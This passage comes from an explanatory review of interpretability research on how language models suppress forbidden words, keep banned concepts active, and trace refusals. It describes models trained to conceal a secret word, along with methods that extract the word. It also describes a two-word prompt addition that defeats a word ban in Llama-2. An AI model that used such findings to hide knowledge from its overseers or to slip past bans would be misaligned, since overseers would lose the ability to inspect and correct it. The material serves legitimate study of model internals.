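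At the deepest level, the researchers changed Gemma's internal representations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each forbidden word, they gave the model the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the feature that responded most strongly to it. While the model wrote its description, they pushed the stream at layer 29 of 34 away from the average direction of those features. In this condition, the prompt for the description did not mention the forbidden words.

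A simpler approach would be to record how a written ban changes the stream and then add that change directly. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) tried this, but the vectors from instructions to leave out a word gave that word a high logit, as the mention account predicts. The researchers instead made a vector from instructions to include the word and subtracted it.

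The next table gives the share of Taboo descriptions that contained no forbidden word, no related form and no leaked target word.

| | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
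| Internal representations changed | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Blocking made forbidden words nearly impossible, so in almost all the remaining failures the model used the target word itself, which the instructions had not explicitly excluded. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did this in 17.5 per cent of descriptions when tokens were blocked, 3.1 per cent when the ban was in the prompt and 12.9 per cent with no ban. A prompt seems to convey something of the game's purpose, while blocking a token only makes way for the next most probable word.

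Compliance with the prompt was 72 per cent without reasoning and 97 per cent with it, so at least some of the avoidance may take place in the written reasoning, where the model can list the forbidden words and try out a draft. But the researchers applied a penalty on repeated tokens only when reasoning was on. In common software, such a penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, which contained the forbidden words, so the penalty may explain part of the difference.

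The kind of ban also affected the descriptions. Human volunteers guessed the target from 38 per cent of the descriptions written under blocking, 31 per cent of those written with changed representations, and 23 per cent of those written under a prompt. Chance could explain these differences, because there were only about 60 descriptions each for blocking and prompting and about 30 for changed representations. In a larger comparison, Gemma guessed the targets from its own descriptions of all 194 cards. The target's first token was among its ten most probable guesses 25 per cent of the time with no ban, 21 per cent with changed representations, 17 to 18 per cent with blocking, and 11 per cent with the prompt.

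The researchers suggest that changing the representations removes the words but keeps the associations that make a description informative. A simpler explanation is that the method often failed to remove the words. About 31 per cent of its descriptions contained a forbidden word and another 12 per cent contained a related form, and forbidden words are the best clues on the card. Of its descriptions that volunteers saw, 45 per cent also switched into another language, compared with 6 per cent under blocking and none under prompting. One of them defined the word for semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin.

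The vagueness of the prompted descriptions is more direct evidence of how models avoid words. If a ban in the prompt only removed the listed words at the last moment, the results should resemble those of blocking, with a substitute for each forbidden word. But Gemma's prompted descriptions were harder to guess than its blocked ones, and the researchers describe prompted models as overly cautious and sparing with information. This suggests the ban changed the content of the descriptions as well as their wording, which fits diversion better than late removal. However, the study recorded only the finished text, so the caution could also come from broad suppression of everything related to the forbidden words.

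## Which parts of a model push a word down?

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed inventory of the components that keep a forbidden word out of an answer. It studied Llama-2-chat, a family of open models from Meta that is now several generations old. Each prompt told the model to answer truthfully with a single word but never to say a forbidden word, then gave the start of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was either the right answer ("California"), a related wrong answer (such as "Florida") or an irrelevant word (such as "floor").

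On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Such a cut would lower a probability of 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. For the internal analysis, the researchers kept only facts that the model could recall and for which the ban lowered the odds at least a hundredfold, so those results cover only bans that worked.

### Thirty-five components out of 1,057

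The smallest version has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward part. Together with the starting vector, that makes 1,057 vectors, which add up to the residual stream where the answer begins. The researchers ran each fact under both kinds of ban. They then took one component's vector from the run that forbade the right answer and put it into the sum from the other run:

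importance of i = average of [ L(r(i, right answer forbidden) + Σ r(j, other word forbidden)) − L(Σ r(k, other word forbidden)) ]

Here r is a component's vector, L gives the log-odds of the right answer, j runs over every component except i, and k runs over all of them. A strongly negative value means the component alone accounts for much of the suppression. Swapping in the top 35 components (28 heads and 7 feed-forward parts) lowered the log-odds of the right answer as much as the real ban did. The 13-billion-parameter version needed 36 components, and the 70-billion-parameter version needed 34.

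The other thousand or so components also affect the output. The swap measures only what a component writes directly at the answer position, so it misses earlier components that the 35 depend on. Some heads also push the forbidden word up, which cancels part of the suppression.

The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for the rest. Their weights also tend to push down whatever word they attend to. In the simplest case, a head attends to "California" in the instruction and adds a vector that pushes "California" down at the answer position. The top head, in layer 18, gave the forbidden word 57 per cent of its attention. But the head ranked twelfth gave it only 0.04 per cent, and another head that fitted the description better was not among the 35. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why even one of these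 heads attends to the words it does.

The substitute answers are consistent with the model removing the banned word late. The model usually gave the answer that had ranked next without the ban, not counting near-duplicates. For example, if that ranking was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", the model would say "Tennis". An early shift toward another kind of response would not explain why the model chose the runner-up so regularly. However, the prompt required a one-word answer, which left much less room for such a shift than a description in Taboo does.

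### An innocent mention of California

One of the suppressing heads, in layer 27, tended to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbade a different word. To exploit this, the researchers forbade "floor" and added "from California" to the opening of the prompt, making it "You are an obedient assistant from California". The model's top answer to the question about the bridge became "San Francisco". The researchers then replaced some components' outputs with those from a run without "from California".

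| Prompt or intervention | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| "Floor" forbidden | 96.3% |
| The same, with "from California" added | 17.7% |
| Top suppressing head restored | 37.3% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four feed-forward parts restored | 94.3% |

The same two words worked on the 13-billion-parameter version, which replied "Sure thing!" The researchers found no such attack on the largest version, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail.

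Wang and colleagues therefore compare the mechanism to "messy heuristics" rather than a simple algorithm. An algorithm that checked the candidate answer against the forbidden word would not have pushed "California" down.

The attack also points to a weakness in the main comparison. In the ordinary prompts, "California" appeared in the instruction only when it was forbidden. A prompt that mentioned California without forbidding anything would show how much of the suppression depends on the ban. Some of it may not, because models also push down words from the prompt without being instructed to.

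### Suppression that nobody asked for

GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains what one of them, in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. For example, when the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier components, which tend to repeat words from the text, make "love" a strong candidate for the next word. The head responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the model's score for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

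The head's weights fit this description. For 85 per cent of the words in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the word, that word is among the ten it lowers most. When the researchers deleted everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output remained. The figure falls to 45 per cent if the effect is measured instead by the size of the change in the model's prediction error on each token.

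The layer-10 head improves the model's predictions on average, but it does harm almost as often as it helps. One example of harm is the well-studied test sentence "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "John". Heads in layer 9 copy "John" to the output. Two later heads, including the layer-10 head, then attend to "John" and make it less likely, though not enough to change the answer. Researchers had already named these two "negative heads" because they systematically pushed down the right answer.

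McDougall and colleagues then disabled the heads that copy "John", and the negative heads pushed against it much less. Rana did not run this test on Qwen. By the standard of this test, copy suppression behaves like editing, since a later component responds to the candidate itself. But here it pushes down the right answer, which nobody has forbidden. It is also uncertain exactly what the head responds to, because the part of the stream that directly encodes the predicted word explained little of the change.

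Feed-forward layers can also push a word down. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Late feed-forward layers often lowered the leading answer's logit. When the researchers disabled an attention layer that promoted the answer, the feed-forward layers lowered it less, and another attention layer often took over some of the promotion. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

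*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) revised this account by looking at single neurons. Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward part adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by how active the neuron is. In the small model Pythia-160M, the last feed-forward part as a whole almost always raised the score of the token in question, but certain neurons inside it lowered that score. When the researchers disabled an earlier head, these neurons lowered it less.

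Rana found that feed-forward parts in Qwen gave a banned word less support when the ban succeeded. Either the supporting neurons were less active or the opposing ones were more active, and the layer's total is not enough to tell which.

### Neurons that lower likely words

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights. They multiplied each neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron raises and lowers. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise a group of related tokens become increasingly common. At the very end, the balance shifts abruptly to suppression neurons, which lower such a group. One of these lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9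 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also reports that suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model examined.

Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token actually belongs to the group they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with the neurons that raise the probability of years to produce a better-calibrated estimate. A model is well calibrated if tokens it gives a 70 per cent probability turn out to be right 70 per cent of the time.

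Training can favour holding back even a word that is usually right. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the leading word is right, raising its probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent lowers the loss by only 0.009. If it is wrong and the correct word has all the remaining probability, the same increase cuts the correct word's probability from 1 to 0.1 per cent and raises the loss by 2.3. McDougall and colleagues give this as one possible reason why negative heads form.

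Other neurons reduce confidence without targeting any particular word. An "entropy neuron" adds a large vector that hardly changes any logit directly but lengthens the final stream, so the final rescaling shrinks all the logits together. If "Paris" has a logit of 10 and the only other likely word has 7, halving both lowers the probability of "Paris" from about 95 to 82 per cent, although it still ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a second kind of neuron, which moves the output toward each token's general frequency and so would raise "the" relative to "Paris" whatever the question.

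*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) suggests that entropy neurons can have a more specific effect. It studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, and found that these neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models. Disabling them significantly changed what the models wrote. A forbidden word is usually in the prompt too, so the same neurons could act on it.

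### From GPT-2 to later models

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, but each had a much weaker effect than those in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, they found no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. Larger models may spread the same work over more heads.

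They also proposed that negative heads form to restrain copying by earlier heads, and suggested checking whether the two develop together during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced a related pair of mechanisms through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same type of sentence, but the suppressing heads they followed push down the wrong name, the one that occurs twice.

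For a period early in training, the models preferred the wrong name. The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Some heads already copied the repeated name to the output, but the head that would later suppress it gave the second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention. A thousand training steps later, as the model began to recover, that head gave the second mention 85 per cent of its attention.

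Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the suppressing head's weights from the fully trained model into the early one. Accuracy rose to between 69 and 89 per cent in the three models, and the preference for the right name moved 35 to 68 per cent of the way to its final strength. This is strong evidence that the early model lacked suppression, although other components clearly also contribute.

Suppression appeared after copying, as one would expect if it develops to restrain copying, but Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce this order for some other reason. They found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another open model, but didn't establish that the same mechanism caused them.

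### When the right answer loses out

Late layers can also push down the correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. The models had to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token and no written reasoning. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3. The base models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the instruction-tuned ones reached about 40 per cent. Base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers evenly.

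Yet the count was present inside the models. The researchers trained linear probes to read it from the residual stream at the end of the word, and tested them on words outside their training data. In most layers the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and they worked even when the model went on to answer wrongly. They were less accurate at the position where the answer begins, which suggests that some of the information had not reached that position.

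Datta and colleagues next applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two base models. They measured the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward part by 8, while the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward part accounted for nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points.

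They call this suppression of the right answer, but the gap would also widen if "1" gained support and nothing pushed against "2", as could happen in a model that tends to answer "1". A gap has to open somewhere in a sample of wrong answers, so the informative result is that much of it opens so late. The probes show that the stream contained the right count, but not that it was ever the leading candidate.

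The researchers also used activation patching. They changed the word or the letter in a prompt, such as "apple" to "ada", and then inserted activations from the original run. Most useful activations moved the model back toward the original answer, but one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved it 10 to 15 per cent in the wrong direction, much as a negative head would. Because the measure compares the right count with its rivals, the head might have been raising the rivals instead of lowering the right count. The researchers did not test whether disabling the late components would make the models count correctly.

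*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It concerns models that take images as well as text, in which an answer that fits the image is often present at an intermediate layer and lost before the output. The proposed remedy mixes the logits from the two stages:

new logits = (1 − λ) · final logits + λ · earlier logits

Increasing λ gives the earlier answer more weight and can bring it back. But the method partly bypasses the late layers, so recovering the answer doesn't show whether those layers had pushed it down or only raised a competing answer.

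### Telling calibration from editing

Components in a model's late layers push down names, years, repeated words and sometimes the right answer, even when the prompt doesn't forbid them. So when late components push down a forbidden word, that doesn't show that the model has a monitor for prohibited content. This is true even if the effect depends on the model already predicting the word, because copy suppression depends on that too.

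What matters is whether the ban changes how a component responds to the candidate. As a rough model, let s be the strength of the word's signal in earlier layers, and let B be 1 if a ban covers the word and 0 if not. Then

push against the word = a · s + b · B + c · s · B

The first term is a general reaction to strong candidates, as in calibration and copy suppression. The second is a fixed push that the ban causes whether or not the word has become a candidate, as in the competition account. The third is an extra reaction to a candidate because it is forbidden, and a monitor for prohibited content would need this term. To estimate all three, researchers would have to artificially strengthen and weaken the word's signal, both with and without a ban.

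The studies of GPT-2 small and the DeepMind model are evidence for the first term. *Forbidden Facts* provides some evidence for the third, because its top heads attended more to the forbidden word when that word was the right answer. But every prompt in that comparison contained a ban, so the extra attention could be ordinary copy suppression. Another of its experiments suggests that the top head wasn't just matching the candidate to the forbidden word. The researchers took the head's query, the vector that determines what it looks for, from a run that forbade the right answer and used it on a prompt that forbade a different word. The more strongly the head had attended to the right answer in the first run, the more strongly it attended to the other forbidden word.

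Copy suppression requires an earlier instance of the word, so a better test needs carefully chosen prompts. One solution is to mention "Paris" in both conditions, as a forbidden word in one and as an assistant's home town in the other. Another is to forbid all cities without naming any, so that the prompt contains no "Paris" for a copy-suppression head to attend to. The prompt should also avoid "Parisian", since the GPT-2 head often pushes down words closely related to the one it attends to.

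Running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version would help show whether post-training builds a new mechanism for bans or strengthens heads that already restrained copying. If it strengthens existing heads, those heads would show the general reaction in both versions, but the extra reaction to forbidden words mainly after post-training.

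## Does the forbidden idea stay active while the model avoids it?

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. The students had to ring a bell whenever they thought of one, and they rang it more than once a minute on average. When the experimenters then told the same students to think about white bears, the students did so more often than others who had been allowed to think about them from the start.

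Wegner later explained this with two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for something else to think about. The other takes little effort and checks for the unwanted thought so that the person can catch any lapse. When someone is tired or busy, the first process weakens but the second continues, which keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. Like the monitor in theories of speech, the second process serves to catch something unwanted, but it also makes the unwanted thought more likely.

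The "white bear" effect could mean two things in a language model. In the weak version, the word X is more active after "do not think about X" than after a prompt that does not contain X. In the strong version, it is more active after the prohibition than after a prompt that mentions X without forbidding it. Reading the word is enough to produce the weak version, so only the strong version would show that the prohibition itself has an effect. Wegner's comparison was closer to the strong version, because both groups of students had heard about white bears.

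Wegner proposed that people find it harder to suppress a thought when their minds are busy. Mann and colleagues borrowed this idea by placing other text after an instruction to avoid a concept. The concept rebounded most after distracting text with meaningful content and least after simple repetition. This roughly fits Wegner's theory, though naming the concept in the instruction may by itself explain much of the rebound.

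### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or avoiding thinking about it. Lindsey had already derived a vector for each word from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that word. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at each token of the copied sentence aligned with this vector, using the vectors of other unrelated words as a baseline.

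All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. The strength jumped from token to token with no obvious pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

Lindsey also tried prompts that contained the word but gave no instruction about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative wording was much smaller or absent, so the models were responding to the instruction, not just to a "don't" near the word. But this control doesn't test the strong white bear effect, which would require comparing "don't think about aquariums" with a plain mention. Comparing with the baseline words can't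 test it either, because the prompt never named them.

The older Claude 3 models still represented the word above baseline in the final layer, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse" to say it. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to baseline by that layer. The fading can't be a reaction to a prohibition, because the word also faded when these models were told to think about it. Newer models may have learned to stop a thought before it reaches their output, or they may simply be more confident about the next token. When a model copies a sentence, there is hardly any doubt about what comes next, and the last layers of a capable model may represent little besides the next token.

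### "Irrelevant" works better than "forbidden"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated this experiment with the J-lens and added the missing comparison. Three Claude 4.5 models copied a sentence after a prompt that mentioned, for example, citrus fruits or the expression 3² − 2. The researchers checked whether a matching word, such as "orange" or "seven", ranked first in the lens at any layer and any copied token. They tried five to eight wordings of each instruction.

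| Prompt | How often the target came first somewhere |
|---|---|
| No instruction and no mention | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but much less often than after a plain mention |
| Plain mention of X, with no instruction | In most trials |
| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a plain mention |
| "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than after a plain mention |

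The researchers liken the failure of "do not think" to the white bear effect, but they found only a weak version of it. Forbidding the model to think about the target left the target about as common as mentioning it did, which is what the mention account predicts. A search like the one Wegner described should have made the target more common than mentioning it did.

The "irrelevant" wording is the more surprising case because, in all three models, the target appears less often than after a plain mention, even though the prompt still mentions it. Mentioning a concept therefore doesn't determine how active it will be, and a model can reduce that activity if the wording is right. The study doesn't establish why this wording works better than a prohibition. Perhaps training data contains far more text in which something is irrelevant than text in which someone forbids a thought.

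These results cover two of the study's three tasks. In the third, counting the characters in each line, none of the instructions had the same pattern of effects, possibly because the task is difficult. The measure also records only whether the target ever came first, so two conditions with similar scores could still differ in how strong the target was or how long it lasted.

A further test used 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and counted a concept as present if it reached the top five at any copied token. Nearly every trial passed, whether the instruction was to think about the concept or not. This was also true of the base model, which had no training as an assistant, so the concept's presence doesn't seem to depend on any learned way of handling bans. (The post-trained model differed in another respect: under the ban, the lens also showed "damn" and words for failure, which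 bear on whether models detect their own unwanted output.)

### Is the probe reading the instruction?

Ramnauth and Scassellati set out to test whether a banned concept stays active while a model writes about something related. They used 136 requests covering 17 concepts, and gave each request in five forms. "Describe an arctic environment" could stand alone or come with one of these additions:

- "Include white bear in the description."
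- "Do not mention white bear."
- "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions."
- "Do not mention flowers."

They trained probes to recognise each concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average scores, out of 1, at the layer where banning the concept by name made the most difference.

| Tokens the probe read | Concept absent | Banned by description | Banned by name | Mentioned |
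|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token (layer 3) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Average of all tokens (layer 1) | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tokens associated with the concept (layer 4) | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last row is weak evidence of how the model handles a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati left out answers that used the banned word, so "white bear" can appear under the ban only in the instruction itself. At layer 0, where attention has not yet moved any information between tokens, the probe gave the banned and mentioned prompts the same score, 0.802, because it was detecting the name. Averaging over all tokens, including the prompt, causes a milder form of the same problem.

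In the first row, the ban scores far above the mention, but this may reflect how the example prompts end rather than the strong white bear effect. The ban ends with "white bear", so its last token comes right after the concept's name, while the mention ends with "in the description". The mention also scores slightly below the prompt without the concept, which makes little sense if this probe measures how active the idea is. Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim the strong effect. Across their experiments, mentions usually scored highest, followed by bans and then prompts without the concept.

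The ban by description is a better test because it never names the concept. Averaged across layers, Llama scored 0.14 when the concept was absent, 0.55 when it was banned by description and 0.77 when it was mentioned. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" is a very strong hint. The effect of this ban peaked at layer 1 in Llama and at layer 0 in Mistral. At layer 0, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the probe can only have picked up words such as "white" and "arctic".

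Vocabulary doesn't obviously explain the rest. In Gemma the effect peaked at the last layer, and in Llama it was stronger in the late layers than in the middle ones, so the later layers may well represent the bear that the description implies. The experiment had no prompt with the same description and no ban, so it can't show whether the ban contributes anything. The mention account predicts this result, since it covers hints as well as names.

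### Attention and leakage

Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for effects on attention and on the finished text, but neither result supports the claim that the forbidden idea stays active as strongly as it first appears to.

On average, the concept's name received about 1.0 per cent of attention under the ban and 1.2 per cent when the prompt asked for the concept. A ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, is a more relevant comparison. The figures were 1.04 per cent for the ban on the concept and 0.95 per cent for the unrelated ban, a difference well within chance, though there were only seven matched pairs.

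Some individual heads did respond more to the ban. The strongest, in layer 14, gave the name 6.8 percentage points more attention under the ban than under the mention, and 5.3 points more than under the unrelated ban. The second comparison again used only seven pairs and had a p-value of 0.0057, which about six of Llama's 1,024 heads would reach by chance. The same head ranked first in both comparisons, so it is worth a closer look, but these results don't show whether it helps keep the word out.

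For the text itself, the researchers scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the banned concept:

| Prompt | Average similarity | Answers that used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Banned by name | 0.284 | 0% |
| Banned by description | 0.282 | 0% |
| Unrelated concept banned | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Concept mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% |

In matched pairs, answers under the ban were closer to the concept than answers to the plain request by 0.012, a tenth of the effect of mentioning the concept. But a ban on an unrelated concept brought the answers even closer, so adding any ban to the request may change the answer a little.

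The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unrelated-ban group includes answers that used the word, and these raise its average. The zeros in the table may also be misleading. Each condition started with 408 answers, but only 375 remain in the condition that banned the word by name. If the other 33 were dropped because they contained the word, the ban failed in 8 per cent of cases, almost as often as the word appeared when it wasn't banned.

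In a more concrete example of leakage from Ramnauth and Scassellati, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. This could happen because the models still represent self-harm internally, or because they switch to a related subject that the request allows.

### A trip with croissants and an iron tower

Another experiment in the J-lens study comes closer to showing what purpose an active but forbidden concept serves. Each of its 63 prompts implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. The researchers used only prompts on which the model did both reliably.

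They then removed the J-lens vector for "France" from the stream. Removing it late in the workspace band, 75 to 92 per cent of the way through the network, made the model less likely to say "France" under either question. Those layers seem to represent the word as something the model is about to say.

Removing it earlier, at 38 to 54 per cent, left the model able to name France when asked to, but when it had to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Disturbing another country's vector by the same amount had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the increase.

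The model seems to have needed its early representation of "France" to avoid giving that answer. If the representation had been an answer the model was about to give, removing it should have made "France" less likely, and it did not. This resembles Wegner's search, which also has to represent the unwanted thought, though here the representation helped and did not cause a rebound. The mention account is right that "France" came from a hint in the prompt, but the representation also affected the output.

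This makes editing harder to detect. A forbidden word may be active in the middle layers because the model is using it as a record of what to exclude, or because it is a candidate for the answer. A lens shows the same word in both cases. The "Paris" test proposed earlier, which weakens the word in early layers and measures how strongly later layers suppress it, could be misleading for the same reason. Suppression might weaken because the candidate was gone, as expected under the editing account, or because the model no longer had a record of which word to suppress.

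### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also keep the word and any hints about it out of the prompt by training the secret into the model's weights. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The training conversations never contained the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

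The researchers then tried to recover the words, with ten attempts per model. For the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply and discarded every token the model had written. For the sparse autoencoder, they picked the features that were most active on average.

| Method | Models whose word was found at least once | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
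| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The word is often visible inside a model that avoids saying it, even though nobody has mentioned it. But on most replies, neither tool ranked the word first, and a second model that only read the hints did better than both. Averaging over a whole reply may partly explain this, since in an example with "smile", the word stood out mainly at a few tokens, such as "a" and "the".

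Later work found the word more reliably by restricting which tokens it examined. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used 21 such models and examined activations only at the two formatting tokens that open each reply. It grouped the activations into regions and kept the regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original Gemma on the same transcripts. In 12 of the 21 models, the secret word was the closest token in the vocabulary to one of these regions, and in 17 it was among the closest four. Both models processed the same hints, so the hints alone can't explain the difference.

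*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used two models, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In the largest secret-keeping model it tested, the descriptions included the secret word at 21 per cent of the tokens in the user's message, so the word was present before the model had written any hint. The figure for the reply was 15 per cent. These descriptions can contain made-up details, but they included another model's secret word at no more than 1.9 per cent of tokens.

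The game itself is also detectable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) searched similar descriptions for words such as "hint", "secret word" and "conceal", and found some for every secret-keeping model built on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The list mixes words about guessing with words about hiding, so a match may only mean that the model represents a guessing game.

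These models are evidence against the mention account as a complete explanation, since a word can be active when no prompt has named it or hinted at it. They are a weaker guide to ordinary models under an ordinary ban. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the "smile" model with the original Gemma on text unrelated to the game. At about half of the positions, "selfies" and "photographers" were among the tokens whose logits training had raised most. Training on one narrow task seems to have biased the whole model toward the subject. Kocher and colleagues also cite an argument that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to interpret for this reason.

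A cleaner comparison would use the same word in two models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) already used suitable models. It compared hints from its secret-keeping models with hints from an ordinary Gemma given the word in its prompt, to check that the secret-keeping models had learned the right word. Reading the activations of both kinds of model while they wrote hints would show how much of the word's activity comes from the prompt and how much from the task.

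### Needed for the hint, or about to be said?

A model can hardly describe a smile without representing one. If the model hints that the thing is contagious and costs nothing, "smile" has to be active for it to choose those properties, much as "spider" was in the question about the animal's legs. That doesn't mean the model was about to write "smile". The readings from the user's message support this view, because the model isn't about to write anything at those tokens.

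The readings from the reply are harder to dismiss. In Cywiński and colleagues' example, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability at around layers 30 to 37, but that probability fell before the final layer. The logit lens reflects the next-token prediction more directly than the J-lens does, and a noun can naturally follow "a" or "the", so "smile" may have been a real candidate at those tokens.

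Cywiński and colleagues also used a prefill, starting the model's answer with words like "My secret word is" and letting it continue. The model gave the word in 2 per cent of attempts before any play and in 57.5 per cent after three turns of the game. This could mean that playing the game brings the word close to being said. But by then the conversation was full of hints, and a different model could guess the word from hints about as often, so the secret-keeping model may have worked out the word from its own hints.

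Researchers could distinguish these roles with two interventions. They could remove the vector for "smile" while the model writes a hint. If the hint becomes vague or wrong, the model was using the word to write the hint. They could also disable whatever lowers "smile" after layer 37. If the model then writes "smile" after "the", it had been about to say the word.

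## When a model refuses, has it already formed the harmful answer?

A refusal excludes a whole answer, which might have run to hundreds of tokens, while a ban on "Paris" excludes only one word. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can't have all of those tokens ready when its reply begins. It could, however, have a leading candidate for the first token of a compliant answer, such as "Here", and some of the important later words could also be active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. In about half of the poems examined, the model activated candidate rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one of them.

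### From the request to the first "I"

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude refuses. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features, many of them easy to link to a concept, replace the feed-forward layers. They could then calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the score of a given output token. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so they worked backwards from that token.

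When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that respond to conversations between a user and an assistant, these activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the score of "I", the first word of the refusal. No answer to the request appears in this chain. This isn't conclusive, because the method looks for whatever affects "I" and could miss a harmful candidate that scored lower. The researchers also say the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

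To refuse some requests, a model must first infer that they are harmful. Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Knowledge that would be part of a harmful answer may therefore be active because the model needs it to recognise the harm, much as a model needed "France" to avoid naming France.

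The researchers suggest that this chain forms because a model learns many categories of harm in pretraining and post-training then connects them to refusal. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed into the general harmful-request features, which respond mostly to conversations. When the researchers extracted features using pretraining text alone, they found very few related to refusal. If they are right, post-training adds a link from reading a request to refusing it, which is different from a check on what the model is about to write.

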